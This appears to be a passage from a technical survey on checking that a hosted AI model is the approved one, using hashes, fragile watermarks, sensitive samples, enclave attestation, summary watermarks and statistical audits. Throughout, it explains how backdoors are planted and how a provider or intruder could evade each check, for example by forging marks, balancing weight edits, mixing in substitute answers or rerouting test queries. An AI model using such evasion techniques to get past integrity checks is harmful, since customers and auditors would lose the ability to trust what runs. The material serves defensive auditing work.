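The verifier wants to know whether the deployed model has weight integrity, meaning that its current weights, θ′, are exactly the weights the customer approved, θ. A model that already contained a backdoor when the customer approved it still has weight integrity if its weights haven't changed.

A small change to a model can badly damage it. In the usual 32-bit number format, flipping one bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Gao and colleagues cite an attack that searches for the most harmful bit flips in a network.

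### Why an ownership mark makes a poor alarm

An ownership mark is designed to survive changes to the model, so it can't reveal the changes it survives. *VertMark* (2026), for example, lists pruning (deleting the less important weights) and quantisation among the changes that its mark should resist.

Recent marks for language models come close to this goal. In tests, the *EditMark* (2025) mark remained largely intact after an epoch of LoRA fine-tuning and had some resistance to quantisation. *OpenStamp* (2026) reports a harsher test, in which Llama 2 7B was trained for up to 2,500 more steps on about 60 million tokens of web text. All the marks tested became harder to detect, though OpenStamp's held up better than the three it was compared with.

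This fading is probably too slow to give a customer a useful measure of tampering. In the vTune trials, five marked records were enough to teach a model a trigger. An intruder could plant a backdoor with about as few records and leave a robust mark almost unchanged.

### Hashing the whole file

A verifier that can read the weights can run an exact test for changes by comparing the hash of the deployed file with that of the approved one. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 gigabytes, which a processor hashing one gigabyte a second would finish in 16 seconds. This test requires no mark in the model and no choice of threshold.

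A matching hash doesn't prove that the provider is running the approved model. He, Zhang and Lee (2018) point out in *VerIDeep* that a dishonest cloud provider can keep the approved file, report its hash on request, and serve a different model. Letting the customer download the file doesn't help, because the provider can hand over the approved copy. Someone the customer trusts, or trusted hardware, has to hash the weights the machine is using.

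The hash also has to cover everything that changes the model's behaviour. LoRA can store its trained weights in a separate small file, called an adapter, which the server loads alongside the original model. A provider that adds an adapter changes the model's answers without changing the main file.

### Fragile marks with access to the weights

Some fragile marks store check values in the weights. *Adaptive White-Box Watermarking with Self-Mutual Check Parameters in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes an earlier scheme that uses the lowest 12 bits of each weight. Overwriting those bits changes a 32-bit weight by less than 0.05%, so it hardly affects the model. Such a scheme computes check values from the remaining bits of a block of weights and writes them into the low bits. If someone later edits the block, its contents no longer match the check values. The check values must depend on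 a secret key, because otherwise the editor could compute new ones.

The earlier scheme detected all the tampering in its tests, identified the affected blocks, and restored part of the network's lost performance. The 2023 paper presents locating and repairing damage as advantages over a hash. These advantages are modest for a customer, who could find the damage by hashing each layer separately and repair it by reloading a clean copy.

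The method is also poorly suited to large language models. Many of them store their weights in bfloat16, which has only seven bits for the fractional part of a number, so using the lowest 12 bits would overwrite part of the exponent, which sets the number's scale. Weights stored in 8 bits are too short for the method.

### Fragile marks that need only queries

A verifier who can't see the weights has to find inputs whose answers change when the weights do. An image classifier gives each class a probability and returns the most probable one. If it gives an image a 90% chance of being a cat and a 10% chance of being a dog, a slight change to the weights will leave the answer at "cat". If the chances are 51% and 49%, the same change could easily change the answer to "dog".

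*Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification* (2023) describes how to make such borderline images. The method starts with an ordinary image and alters it in many small steps, each meant to reduce the variance of the predicted probabilities. The variance is 0.16 for the 90–10 image and 0.0001 for the 51–49 one. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, the finished images typically differed from the originals by half a brightness level on a scale of 255. They could reveal changes of around 0.0001 in the model's parameters.

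The process uses only the model's predicted probabilities. A customer who never sees the weights could therefore make their own test images, as long as the interface returns probabilities and the provider hasn't yet changed the model.

A borderline image may fail to reveal a change to the model, because the change can push the image further into the class it already belongs to. Gao, Tang and Yin (2024), in *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection*, address this with pairs of images on opposite sides of the boundary between two classes, so that whichever way the boundary moves, it approaches one of them. *Neural network fragile watermarking with no model performance degradation* (2022) trains a second network to generate trigger images that are sensitive to fine-tuning.

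### Finding the most sensitive inputs

He, Zhang and Lee detect changes to a model without embedding anything in it. They search for inputs whose outputs change most when the weights change, and call them sensitive samples. The customer uses the approved model to find these inputs and record the correct outputs, then sends the same inputs to the deployed model and checks whether the outputs match.

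Let *f*(*W*, *x*) be the model's outputs for input *x* and weights *W*, and let Δ*w* be an unknown change to the weights. For a small change, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

*f*(*W* + Δ*w*, *x*) ≈ *f*(*W*, *x*) + *J*(*x*)Δ*w*.

*J*(*x*) is a table of derivatives, which shows how much each output moves per unit of change in each weight. The customer doesn't know Δ*w*, so it looks for an input that makes the whole table large:

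*v* = argmax over *x* of ‖*J*(*x*)‖²,

where ‖*J*(*x*)‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries. The search has two constraints. Every pixel must stay between 0 and 255, and the result must stay within a distance ε of a natural image, so that the provider can't easily recognise it as a test.

An example with one output and two weights illustrates the benefit of the search. Suppose *y* = 3*w*₁ + 4*w*₂ for one input and *y* = 0.3*w*₁ + 0.4*w*₂ for another. The sums of squared derivatives are 25 for the first input and 0.25 for the second. Increasing *w*₁ by 0.01 changes the output by 0.03 for the first, more sensitive input and by 0.003 for the second.

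In the same example, raising *w*₁ by 0.04 and lowering *w*₂ by 0.03 leaves the first output unchanged, because 3 × 0.04 − 4 × 0.03 = 0. He, Zhang and Lee treat the change in output as proportional to the size of *J*, but that holds only on average, when Δ*w* is equally likely to point in any direction. An attacker who knows the test inputs can choose a direction that leaves their outputs unchanged, so the customer has to keep the inputs secret.

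If a neuron outputs zero for a test input, the weights that multiply that output don't affect the answer, so the input can't reveal changes to them. The customer therefore generates many candidate inputs and selects them one at a time, each time choosing the one that activates the most neurons that earlier selections did not activate. In one example from *VerIDeep*, ten images together activated 3,296 of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. They would not have revealed a change made only to the weights that multiply the outputs of the other 800.

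### How many queries it took

*Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, the conference version of this work by He, Zhang and Lee, reports tests on four kinds of altered image classifier. One was a face-recognition model with a backdoor that made it identify anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses as the same person. Two were traffic-sign models trained on poisoned data, one to mistake stop signs for any other sign and the other to read them as 100 km/h speed limit signs. The last was a model compressed from 32-bit to 8-bit weights, which lowered its accuracy only from 87.6% to 86.9%.

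The customer detected a change if at least one image received a different top label. The table shows how often the customer missed a change and how many images it needed to reduce that rate to one in 10,000.

| Change | Missed with 1 image | Missed with 2 | Missed with 3 | Sensitive images needed | Ordinary images needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in face recognition | 5.93% | 0.22% | 0.00% | 3 | 38 |
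| Stop sign read as any other sign | 12.26% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 3 | 166 |
| Stop sign read as one chosen sign | 2.20% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 3 | 155 |
| Compression to 8 bits | 48.93% | 15.56% | 4.72% | 25 | 252 |

Reaching a miss rate of one in 100 million took three or four sensitive images for the first three changes and 31 for compression. The compression results aren't entirely consistent, since the miss rate is 0.04% with eight images in one part of the paper, but reaching 0.1% takes 18 in another. Either way, the test needs few queries. Generating one image took 3.2 seconds on a single GPU, so the 500 candidates that He and colleagues used would take about 27 minutes.

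Changes to a model are easier to detect when the interface returns more information about each prediction. In *VerIDeep*, one image was enough to detect the compressed model in every trial when the interface returned the three most likely labels instead of only the top one.

These rates come from repeated selection of test images, with one altered model described for each attack. They show that the choice of images hardly matters, but give less assurance that other kinds of attack would be detected. The search also considered only the weights in the last layer, on the grounds that every existing attack changed that layer, so the main tests don't cover an attack that leaves it unchanged. *VerIDeep* includes a broader experiment, in which random noise added to 1% of the weights was detected more than 95% of the time, but the model had only one layer.

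He and colleagues tested an attacker who generates sensitive images and trains the altered model to give the correct outputs for them. This extra training made the alteration easier to detect, probably because it moved the weights even further from the original. With one test image, the miss rate fell from 12.26% to 4.82% for the attack that makes the model read a stop sign as any other sign.

The guarantee that an honest provider will never fail the test assumes that a model with the same weights gives the same answers. This requires the provider's hardware to repeat the computation exactly, which different GPUs often don't. At 32 bits, rounding errors are tiny compared with most edits to a model. In bfloat16, a single rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%, and the model's answer on a test image chosen for its sensitivity might change when an honest provider replaces its GPUs. A careful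 customer would run the test images on several types of hardware and discard any that gave different answers.

### What this offers a language-model customer

Sensitive samples don't transfer directly to language models. A search can change a pixel slightly, but in text it has to replace a whole token, which may make the prompt look strange. If the verifier has a copy of the approved model, it can instead use TOPLOC or Token-DiFR, which check answers to ordinary prompts.

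*TrustSeed* (Alsharkawy, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) addresses bit flips and backdoors in language models that run on customers' own devices. Its protocol sends fresh challenges, so that a device can't prepare its responses in advance, and compares the model's output distribution with that of a reference copy. The paper reports detecting changes as small as a single bit.

The firm with 100,000 records has no reference copy. It could ask a trusted auditor to make the test inputs, or it could record the model's answers to a few hundred ordinary questions on the day it accepts the model. In the table, tests with ordinary images took 38 to 252 queries, and a change has more chances to show up in a long text answer than in a single label. The provider would have to switch off random sampling for these questions or fix the seed. Comparing later answers with the recorded ones can only show that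 the model has changed since that day, and the provider could defeat the test by recognising the repeated questions and sending them to the old model.

### Marks checked by trusted hardware

Trusted hardware can inspect the running model without giving the customer the weights. In attestation, hardware certifies the software on a machine. *DeepAttest* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) combines attestation with a mark in the weights. Its purpose was to help device makers stop users from running unauthorised models, but its enclave would also abort an authorised model if someone had damaged its mark.

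DeepAttest gives each device a secret code of zeros and ones. To embed the code in a model, the vendor turns it into a target vector *f* and fine-tunes the model with the loss

*L* = *L*₀ + *γ* × mean squared error(*f* − *Xw*).

*L*₀ is the usual task loss, *X* is a secret matrix, and *w* is a list of averages computed from the weights in the marked layer. The number *γ*, set to 0.1 in the experiments, controls the strength of the mark.

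The paper works through a seven-bit code, 0010111. The vendor has seven secret vectors, *u*₁ to *u*₇, all at right angles to one another. It adds each vector that corresponds to a 1 and subtracts each that corresponds to a 0, so

*f* = −*u*₁ − *u*₂ + *u*₃ − *u*₄ + *u*₅ + *u*₆ + *u*₇.

During a check, the enclave copies the marked layer into secure memory, computes *Xw*, and compares it with each vector in turn to recover the signs. The enclave lets the model continue if the signs give 0010111 and stops it if even one bit is wrong. Adding small amounts of random noise to the marked layer caused errors.

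The check can miss changes because Chen and colleagues marked only 10% to 13% of each model's weights. They shuffled the weights in memory to hide which ones carried the mark from attackers, but if a tenth of the memory blocks are marked, an attacker who changes one block at random still misses the mark nine times out of ten.

The averaging creates the other blind spot. The noise tests didn't cover it, but it follows from the formula. For each input to the marked layer, DeepAttest averages the weights connecting that input to all the outputs. If an attacker adds 0.1 to one of those weights and subtracts 0.1 from another, the average stays the same, and so does the code. An attacker could balance changes this way in every layer without knowing the secret matrix or where the mark is.

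On an Intel processor, checking once every 100 images increased running time by 7.2% and energy use by 4.1% on average. On a GPU, the increases were 4.4% and 1.2%, but Chen and colleagues had to simulate the GPU's enclave because no such product existed. Running the whole model inside the Intel processor's enclave took more than 12 times as long as running it normally.

### From DeepAttest to AttestLLM

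Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttestLLM*, extended the idea to language models of 1 billion to 15 billion weights. They mark every layer, with an average of 20 bits each, and put the mark in the layer's output instead of in averages of its weights. For layer *i*, the vendor minimises

|*P*ᵢ(*M*′ᵢ(*A*ᵢ₋₁)) − *B*ᵢ| + *α*‖*M*′ᵢ − *M*ᵢ‖².

*A*ᵢ₋₁ is the layer's input when the model processes a secret set of texts, *M*′ᵢ is the marked layer, and *P*ᵢ (written *WM*ᵢ in the paper) is a secret matrix that converts the layer's output into bits. The loss is small when those bits match the chosen mark *B*ᵢ and the marked layer stays close to the original, *M*ᵢ.

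The enclave stores the secret inputs in encrypted form, so it can test any layer without running the layers before it. After every 100 tokens, it picks a few layers at random, copies them into secure memory, and feeds them their stored inputs. If any bit of the output doesn't match, or if the check doesn't happen on time, the system stops the model.

On an ARM processor, the checks increased the time per token by 9.3% for 4-bit models and 8.3% for 8-bit models, and energy use by 7.3% and 7.0%. Running the entire model in the enclave increased the time by 473% and 626%. The marks had little effect on quality. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by an average of 0.62% at 4 bits and 0.07% at 8 bits.

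These results don't easily apply to outsourced computation. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues assume the attacker is someone like a reseller and the device's operating system can be trusted. Software beneath the operating system monitors the model's memory and should block an added LoRA adapter, or a second model that answers while the approved one goes to the enclave. A cloud provider normally controls its own operating system, so a customer would need hardware that prevented the provider from tampering with this monitoring.

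A customer with such hardware might not need a mark. Once the enclave has copied a layer into secure memory, it can hash the layer and compare the result with a stored value. This would reveal any change, even to a single bit, including changes that DeepAttest's averages hide, and it requires no fine-tuning. Neither paper compares its mark with a hash of the same layers. The mark may be more convenient for a device maker, since one secret code can cover many authorised models, but this doesn't help a customer who approved only one model.

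### A one-layer edit, an 8-bit copy and a small fine-tune

Suppose an intruder edits one layer of a 32-layer model. The customer should want an alarm, since nobody authorised the edit and one layer may be enough for a backdoor. A hash of the running weights would always change, but AttestLLM checks only four random layers per round on a model of this size, so each round has a 28/32 (87.5%) chance of missing the edited layer. The chance of missing it in all of the first ten rounds, or 1,000 tokens, is 0.875¹⁰, about 26%. It takes 35 rounds to get below 1%. Even when AttestLLM checks the edited layer, it detects the edit only if one of the layer's watermark bits has changed.

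An 8-bit copy should trigger an alarm if the customer paid for the 16-bit model, but not if the contract allows any copy that answers equally well. A hash of the file changes in either case. Outputs on sensitive samples also change after compression, though less than after a backdoor is added. Marks in the weights may barely change. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues marked a 16-layer model and then quantised it to 4 bits, 14 of the layers still passed perfectly. They regarded the two failures as a defect and added another round of marking after quantisation.

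A small fine-tune should trigger an alarm unless the customer ordered it, even if the provider says it has improved the model. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned four of the 32 layers in an 8-bit Llama 3 8B on a set of toxic conversations, and the marks in all four layers failed verification. With four layers altered, the chance of escaping detection in ten rounds of checks is about 0.35%. When they fine-tuned the whole model, the marks in every layer failed.

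None of these tests can distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one. He, Zhang and Lee acknowledge this limit and say the customer must generate new test images after every legitimate update.

### How tolerance lets other changes through

A provider with good reasons to compress models might ask the customer to accept a lower match score. The AttestLLM results suggest that this could let other changes pass. After quantisation to 4 bits, the marked model still matched 97.2% of its bits. The model with four fine-tuned layers matched 94.1%, a loss of about 1.5 percentage points per layer, so a model with one altered layer would match about 98.5%. Any threshold low enough to accept the quantised model would therefore accept the one-layer edit too. The figures come from models of different sizes, so the exact gap may vary, but a total score can't distinguish slight damage throughout a model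 from serious damage in one place.

Comparing the weights directly and allowing for rounding has a similar problem. If 8-bit quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of 0.004, it moves each weight by at most 0.002, so a verifier could accept any model whose weights are all within 0.002 of the approved ones. In a neuron that adds up 4,096 inputs, each equal to 1 or −1 and multiplied by its own weight, ordinary rounding errors have random signs and mostly cancel, changing the total by about 0.07. An attacker can instead move each weight by the full 0.002, choosing the direction to match the sign of the input that a particular trigger produces. When the trigger appears, the changes add up and move the total by 8.2, more than 100 times as far. On other inputs, they mostly cancel.

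Gao and colleagues list several semi-fragile marks, which are meant to survive acceptable changes to a model and break under others. Such a mark needs a rule for which changes are acceptable, and an attacker who knows the rule can try to make only changes it allows.

The customer can avoid the problem by approving particular versions instead of a range of changes. If the customer will accept an 8-bit copy, the provider can make that copy in advance. The customer or its auditor tests the copy, checking for backdoors as far as possible, and adds its hash to a list of approved models. Each new version needs another round of testing, but any model that isn't on the list fails, however close its weights are to an approved model's.

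## Watermarks in generated text as evidence of which model answered

Even if the approved weights are intact on its disk, a provider may advertise one model and answer customers with another, which is called model substitution. It may do this to save money, or it may redirect requests to another version when the advertised one is overloaded. Cai and colleagues define an honest provider as one whose service gives every possible answer the same probability as the advertised model would. The definition uses probabilities because answers are partly random, so one unexpected answer doesn't prove substitution.

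### Counting favoured tokens

A provider can mark the text a model generates. In the type of watermark that *RLSpoofer* (2026) calls logit-based, a secret key divides the vocabulary into favoured ("green") tokens and the rest. The software slightly raises the scores of green tokens during generation, so the model picks them more often. Anyone with the key can count the green tokens in a text and test whether there are more than unmarked text would be expected to contain.

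Let *T* be the number of tokens in the text, *γ* the share of the vocabulary that is green, and *C* the number of green tokens found. The standardised score is

*z* = (*C* − *γT*)/√(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*)).

If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. A text with 125 green tokens has 25 more than expected, which gives *z* = 3.54. If each token has an independent 50% chance of being green, about one in 4,000 unmarked texts of this length will contain at least 125 green tokens.

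That figure depends on the assumption that unmarked text uses green tokens half the time. Many schemes choose a new green set for each token, which helps keep the assumption roughly true. With a fixed set, the normal share of green tokens depends heavily on whether common words such as "the" and "of" are in the set. If they raise that share to 60%, the expected count is 120 and the same 125 matches give a score of only 0.72.

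Even a reliable high score wouldn't identify the model because, as Cai and colleagues point out, a provider can use the same watermark for several models. A cheaper substitute's answers would then carry the same watermark as the advertised model's.

### SumMark gives each model its own tokens

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes SumMark, a system that gives every model a different secret set of tokens. SumMark watermarks the reasoning summary, a short explanation that some services show with the answer while hiding the model's full reasoning. It uses the summary because the wording can vary without affecting the answer, whereas a correct number or a working program leaves little choice of words.

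The scheme needs a trusted auditor and a provider willing to cooperate before the service starts. An identity is a model family and size, such as Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights. The auditor prepares each one as follows:

1. It enrols the model, using a trusted reference copy.
2. It uses a secret key to choose the model's green tokens, which make up 30% of the vocabulary. Any two models share at most 30% of their green tokens.
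3. It trains a LoRA adapter that makes the model favour those tokens.
4. It generates summaries with the model and adapter, and records how many green tokens they contain at each length. It sets a threshold that about 1% of these genuine summaries fall below.

The adapter's training loss is

*L* = *L*_summary + 0.5 *L*_mark + 0.5 *L*_separation.

The first term rewards good summaries, the second rewards the model for giving more probability to its own green tokens, and the third penalises it for giving almost as much to another model's green tokens. The provider switches the adapter on only to write the summary.

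To check a summary *s* of *T* tokens that supposedly came from model *m*, the auditor counts the tokens from *m*'s set, *C*ₘ(*s*), and computes

*Z*ₘ(*s*) = (*C*ₘ(*s*) − *μ*ₘ(*T*))/*σ*ₘ(*T*),

where *μ*ₘ(*T*) and *σ*ₘ(*T*) are the mean and standard deviation for genuine summaries of that length. This reverses the usual watermark test. A genuine summary scores near zero, and a low score is the reason for suspicion. Suppose genuine 200-token summaries average 110 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 8. If the counts follow a normal distribution, the 1% threshold is about 91. A summary with 105 green tokens passes, while one with 70 scores −5 and fails.

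To identify which model answered, the auditor computes the score for every enrolled model and picks the one with the highest score. This method can identify only enrolled models, but the basic test can reject a substitute the auditor has never seen. In trials that left the substitute out of the adapters' separation training, the test still rejected more than 99% of the substitute's summaries.

The 30% limit on overlap is loose, because two random sets that each contain 30% of the vocabulary already share about 30% of their tokens. A stricter limit would restrict how many models the auditor could enrol. The paper's formula for the maximum simplifies to 1 + (1 − *ρ*)/(*ρ* − *τ*), where *ρ* is the share of green tokens and *τ* is the largest overlap allowed. With *ρ* at 30% and *τ* at 20%, the maximum is only eight models.

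### How well the summaries identified the model

Zhang, Sun and colleagues enrolled three sizes of Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. They tested seven substitutions on mathematics, programming and general questions. The table gives the share of substituted summaries detected when the test wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. T5 and BERT are language models trained to recognise a model's style from unmarked summaries.

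| Task | SumMark: average, worst pair | T5: average, worst pair | BERT: average, worst pair | Correct attribution: SumMark, T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 99.9%, 99.6% | 86.8%, 63.6% | 76.8%, 12.3% | 99.6%, 91.3% |
| General questions | 97.5%, 87.4% | 52.1%, 0% | 54.4%, 8.8% | 97.2%, 95.8% |
| Programming | 100%, 100% | 74.9%, 10.5% | 65.7%, 0% | 96.8%, 98.4% |

SumMark's weakest result was for the 1.5-billion model posing as the 7-billion one on general questions.

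Because the auditor tests each summary separately, a provider can't hide a few substitutions among many genuine answers. If it substitutes 50 of 1,000 mathematics answers, the auditor would expect to flag nearly all 50, plus about ten of the 950 genuine ones. An honest provider would have about ten flags in total.

The mark may not account for all of these results. On programming tasks, the same token count detected 93% to 100% of substitutions even when the adapters were trained without either marking term. The evidence for the mark is stronger on mathematics. When every model had an adapter trained on unmarked summaries, T5 detected 89.4% of substitutions on average and 65.5% for the worst pair. SumMark detected 99.8% and 99.2% with the same number of training examples. A single green set shared by all the models detected almost no substitutions.

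Enrolling more models also made the task harder. With 1,000 training examples per model, SumMark's average detection rate on mathematics fell from 99.9% for four models to 74.6% for eight, then rose to 81.9% for twelve. T5 did slightly better than SumMark with six models. With twelve models, SumMark attributed 87.8% of summaries to the correct model.

The answers in mathematics and programming were about as good with marking as without it. Accuracy in mathematics changed by less than one percentage point for every model, and the share of programs that worked changed by between −0.9 and +1.4 points. These scores don't show whether the marked summaries remained accurate or readable. The paper's example of a marked summary from the 7-billion model, on a method in physics called NEGF, includes the ungrammatical sentence "This is because the NEGF is an powerful to the behavior".

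### Compressed copies of the advertised model

Zhang, Sun and colleagues treat an 8-bit or 4-bit copy as having the same identity as the 16-bit original. The copy uses the same green tokens and the same adapter, so the ordinary mark barely distinguishes the two. Detection was below 2% in every case until they added a training term that made the model use green tokens more often at 16 bits than in simulated compressed versions.

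With that term, the test detected 92% to 99.9% of summaries from 8-bit copies of the three larger models and 97% to 100% from 4-bit copies, depending on the model and task. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it detected only 4% to 45% at 8 bits and 34% to 79% at 4 bits. A customer who paid for full precision could use the extra term, but one whose contract allows compression should leave it out, because an honest provider may otherwise fail the test.

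### Rewritten and forged summaries

Shuffling the sentences, deleting words or shortening the text had almost no effect, with at least 99.5% of substitutions still detected. In a rewriting test that mixed in a second language, the average detection rate fell to 79.0%, and the worst pair's fell to 57.4%.

A cheating provider gains nothing by removing the mark, because an unmarked summary fails. But an honest provider can also fail if it translates or edits its summaries, because this lowers the summaries' watermark scores. If the auditor lowers the threshold to avoid accusing the honest provider, more summaries from substitute models pass as well.

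The main threat from a cheating provider is forgery, which the watermarking literature calls spoofing. *MarkSec* (2026) defines it as producing text that a detector accepts but the genuine marking process didn't create. *RLSpoofer* describes three approaches: making small edits that change the meaning of genuinely marked text, repeatedly querying the detector, and training another model to imitate marked text. *DITTO* (2025) reports that imitation works on more than one family of watermark, including schemes that mark text through random sampling instead of changing the token scores.

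According to *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025), making the green set depend on the text's meaning helps against forgery, but the software that judges it often misses small edits that greatly change the meaning. Newer versions train that software to notice such edits. Most of this research aims to protect a model's owner from blame for text the model didn't write, whereas in outsourcing the forger is the provider itself, which can legitimately produce as much genuine marked text as it likes.

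Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested two forgeries by a provider that had seen marked summaries but didn't have the key, the token sets or the adapter. When the provider estimated the green tokens from the text, 4.2% of forged summaries passed on average and 21.6% in the worst case. Training the substitute model to imitate the summaries worked better. The pass rate stayed below 5% for four of the seven model pairs, but reached 62.9% when the provider substituted Qwen 3B for Llama 3B, which would save little money because the two are the same size. The pass rate was 25% when it substituted Llama 3B for Qwen 7B, which would be more profitable.

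A provider that forged every summary would still find it hard to pass a longer audit. Suppose the auditor checks 20 summaries and tolerates two failures. If the results are independent, an honest provider passes 99.9% of the time, while a forger with a 62.9% pass rate per summary passes about 0.7% of the time. A provider that forged only a tenth of its summaries would be harder to catch, because its failure rate would be 4.6%, against 1% for an honest provider. The auditor would then need hundreds of summaries to tell the two apart. The auditor should also not tell the provider which summaries failed, since some forgeries improve with feedback from the detector.

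### A genuine summary of a substitute's answer

SumMark's main limit, which Zhang, Sun and colleagues state, is that a marked summary doesn't show which model wrote the answer if the provider generates the two separately. A provider could answer with a cheaper model, then have the advertised model summarise the answer with its adapter switched on. The summary would carry a genuine mark, so the provider wouldn't need to forge one.

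This would preserve most of the savings. If the reasoning and answer take 3,000 tokens and the summary takes 150, the advertised model generates only about 5% of the text. It also has to read what the cheap model wrote, but reading costs less per token than writing. Comparing the summary with the answer wouldn't expose the substitution, because the advertised model can summarise another model's answer accurately.

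Zhang, Sun and colleagues say that evidence about the answer requires either a further link between the answer and the marked summary or attestation by the provider's hardware. When Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B in a trusted execution environment on an NVIDIA H100, throughput fell by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and 15% with one. Such attestation could identify the model that wrote the answer and would make the marked summary largely unnecessary, but the provider must offer it and the customer must trust the hardware's manufacturer.

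### Can a provider use an adapter without copying it?

SumMark assumes that the provider can run the adapter but can't extract its weights or the secret token sets. Anyone who fully controls the machine can normally copy the adapter from memory. Zhang, Sun and colleagues suggest that the auditor could host the adapter itself or put it inside a protected program, but they don't build or test either.

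If the auditor hosts the adapter, the auditor needs to run at least part of the advertised model to write each summary. The summary is then evidence that the auditor's copy works, but not evidence of which model answered the customer. The provider would also have to send the auditor its customers' questions, and probably the hidden reasoning.

Putting the adapter in an enclave on the provider's machine avoids this. If the enclave contains the whole model, it can attest to the model directly. If it contains only the adapter, it has to exchange intermediate results with the model outside, and the provider may learn about the adapter from them.

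A provider that copied the adapter couldn't load it directly into a smaller model, because LoRA adapters fit only models with layers of the right dimensions. But it could load the adapter into a compressed or secretly fine-tuned copy of the same model. It could also study how the adapter changes the model's choice of words, which should make forgery easier. The published forgery rates don't cover providers that have copied the adapter, and may underestimate the risk when only a contract prevents copying.

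### Audits that need no mark

An auditor can avoid adapters by comparing a service's ordinary answers with answers known to come from the advertised model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this by counting positions at which two answers have the same token. Let *A* be the average count for two answers from the reference model, *B* for two answers from the service, and *C* for one of each. The distance between them is

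*A* + *B* − 2*C*.

If the averages are 8, 9 and 6, the distance is 5. For two samples from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. To find the p-value, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the two sets of answers together, splits them at random, and counts how often the new distance is at least as large as the original.

With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected compression and watermarking with a median probability of 77.4%, but it could barely distinguish 16-bit from 32-bit weights. When it compared characters instead of tokens, it detected every complete swap between unrelated models, but only about three quarters of the swaps between some Llama versions. The test also flags a watermark as a change to the model, so a provider that watermarked its answers could fail. Watermarking only the summary avoids this problem.

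In summer 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial services for Llama models, for less than $1 per audit, and flagged 11 whose output differed from that of Meta's published weights. One company's Llama 3 8B differed about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. This doesn't prove that the company substituted another model, because its answers also varied less than they should have, which a wrong sampling setting could explain.

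Cai and colleagues showed that a provider could defeat the test by mixing in answers from an 8-bit copy of the model. When only 20% of the answers came from the copy, the test did no better than chance. Simpler audits were worse. A hidden instruction could usually make a model claim to be a different one, and questions about its size or precision produced reliable answers less than 5% of the time. Switching off random sampling and comparing a service's answers with those of a local copy didn't work either, because commercial services never exactly matched the local copy across 100 questions.

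*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied equality testing to "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without authorisation. At one reseller, answers from the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed statistically from those of the official models on two benchmarks. According to the paper, passing the test does not prove that a model is genuine, since the test covers only the sampled prompts.

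Some newer audits can be stricter because they use more information. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probabilities that some services return with each token, and can detect a single step of fine-tuning. Cai and colleagues consider such probabilities the strongest evidence available from software, but a provider can stop supplying them. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only the service's text and a local copy of the genuine model. It hasn't been tested against a provider that knows how the audit works.

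Honest providers use different settings, which makes all these tests harder to calibrate. They may add instructions to every prompt or discourage repeated words, and both change the answers without changing the model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, calibrated two earlier tests to accept a range of such settings. With 200 requests, neither test could then detect a provider that substituted 10% of its short answers.

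*API-TAIL* proposes measuring how improbable each answer is under a local copy of the advertised model. The auditor first adjusts for any shift across the whole batch, which probably comes from the provider's settings, then counts the answers that are still unusually improbable. The audit costs less than $0.16 in requests and takes two to eight minutes on a GPU. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 apparently honest services. The test detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings.

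The exceptions show how much the settings matter. With ordinary user settings, the test had a 69% chance of detecting an older Qwen model that supplied 10% of the answers through one provider. When the same model came from the developer's own platform, the chance was zero, even with twice as many requests.

A customer who buys access to a model through a reseller can compare the reseller's service with the official one without having the weights. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask both services to make arbitrary choices, such as picking a number or a colour. Models differ in how often they pick each option, and a standard statistical test compares these frequencies. Asking five questions 50 times each was enough for more than 99.5% correct decisions on the four models in the cost analysis. Each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, after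 an initial 5,000 requests to the official service. But changes in settings could also make a reseller fail the test, and a reseller that recognised the questions could send them to the genuine model.

| Audit | Requests in the main test | What the auditor needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SumMark | One summary per decision | Enrolment, the key and a protected adapter | The provider can generate the summary separately from the answer |
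| Model equality testing | 250 | Reference answers from the advertised model | Mixed answers and different honest settings |
| Counting surprising answers | 200 | The advertised model's weights | Some substitutes from closely related models |
| Comparing arbitrary choices | 250 | Access to a trusted service | Recognisable questions and changed settings |

The firm with 100,000 records can check its fine-tuned model only by comparing current answers with those recorded when it accepted the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) aims to reduce the number of tokens such comparisons need. If the provider gave an auditor the weights, the auditor could enrol the model in SumMark. It could also use TOPLOC or Token-DiFR, which need more computation per check but test the answer itself.

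## What a detected mark does and does not prove

To treat a detected mark as evidence of a computation, the customer needs four premises:

1. Only the agreed computation produces the mark cheaply.
2. Any unauthorised change to the model destroys the mark.
3. Testing for the mark is cheap.
4. The test stays reliable when the customer repeats it.

If all four hold, a detected mark would be almost as good as re-execution. A provider that wants to save money would have no reason to cheat, because every other way of getting the mark would cost at least as much as honest work. A provider or intruder with another motive couldn't hide a change, because the change would destroy the mark. The check would also cost the customer very little, and they could repeat it the next month.

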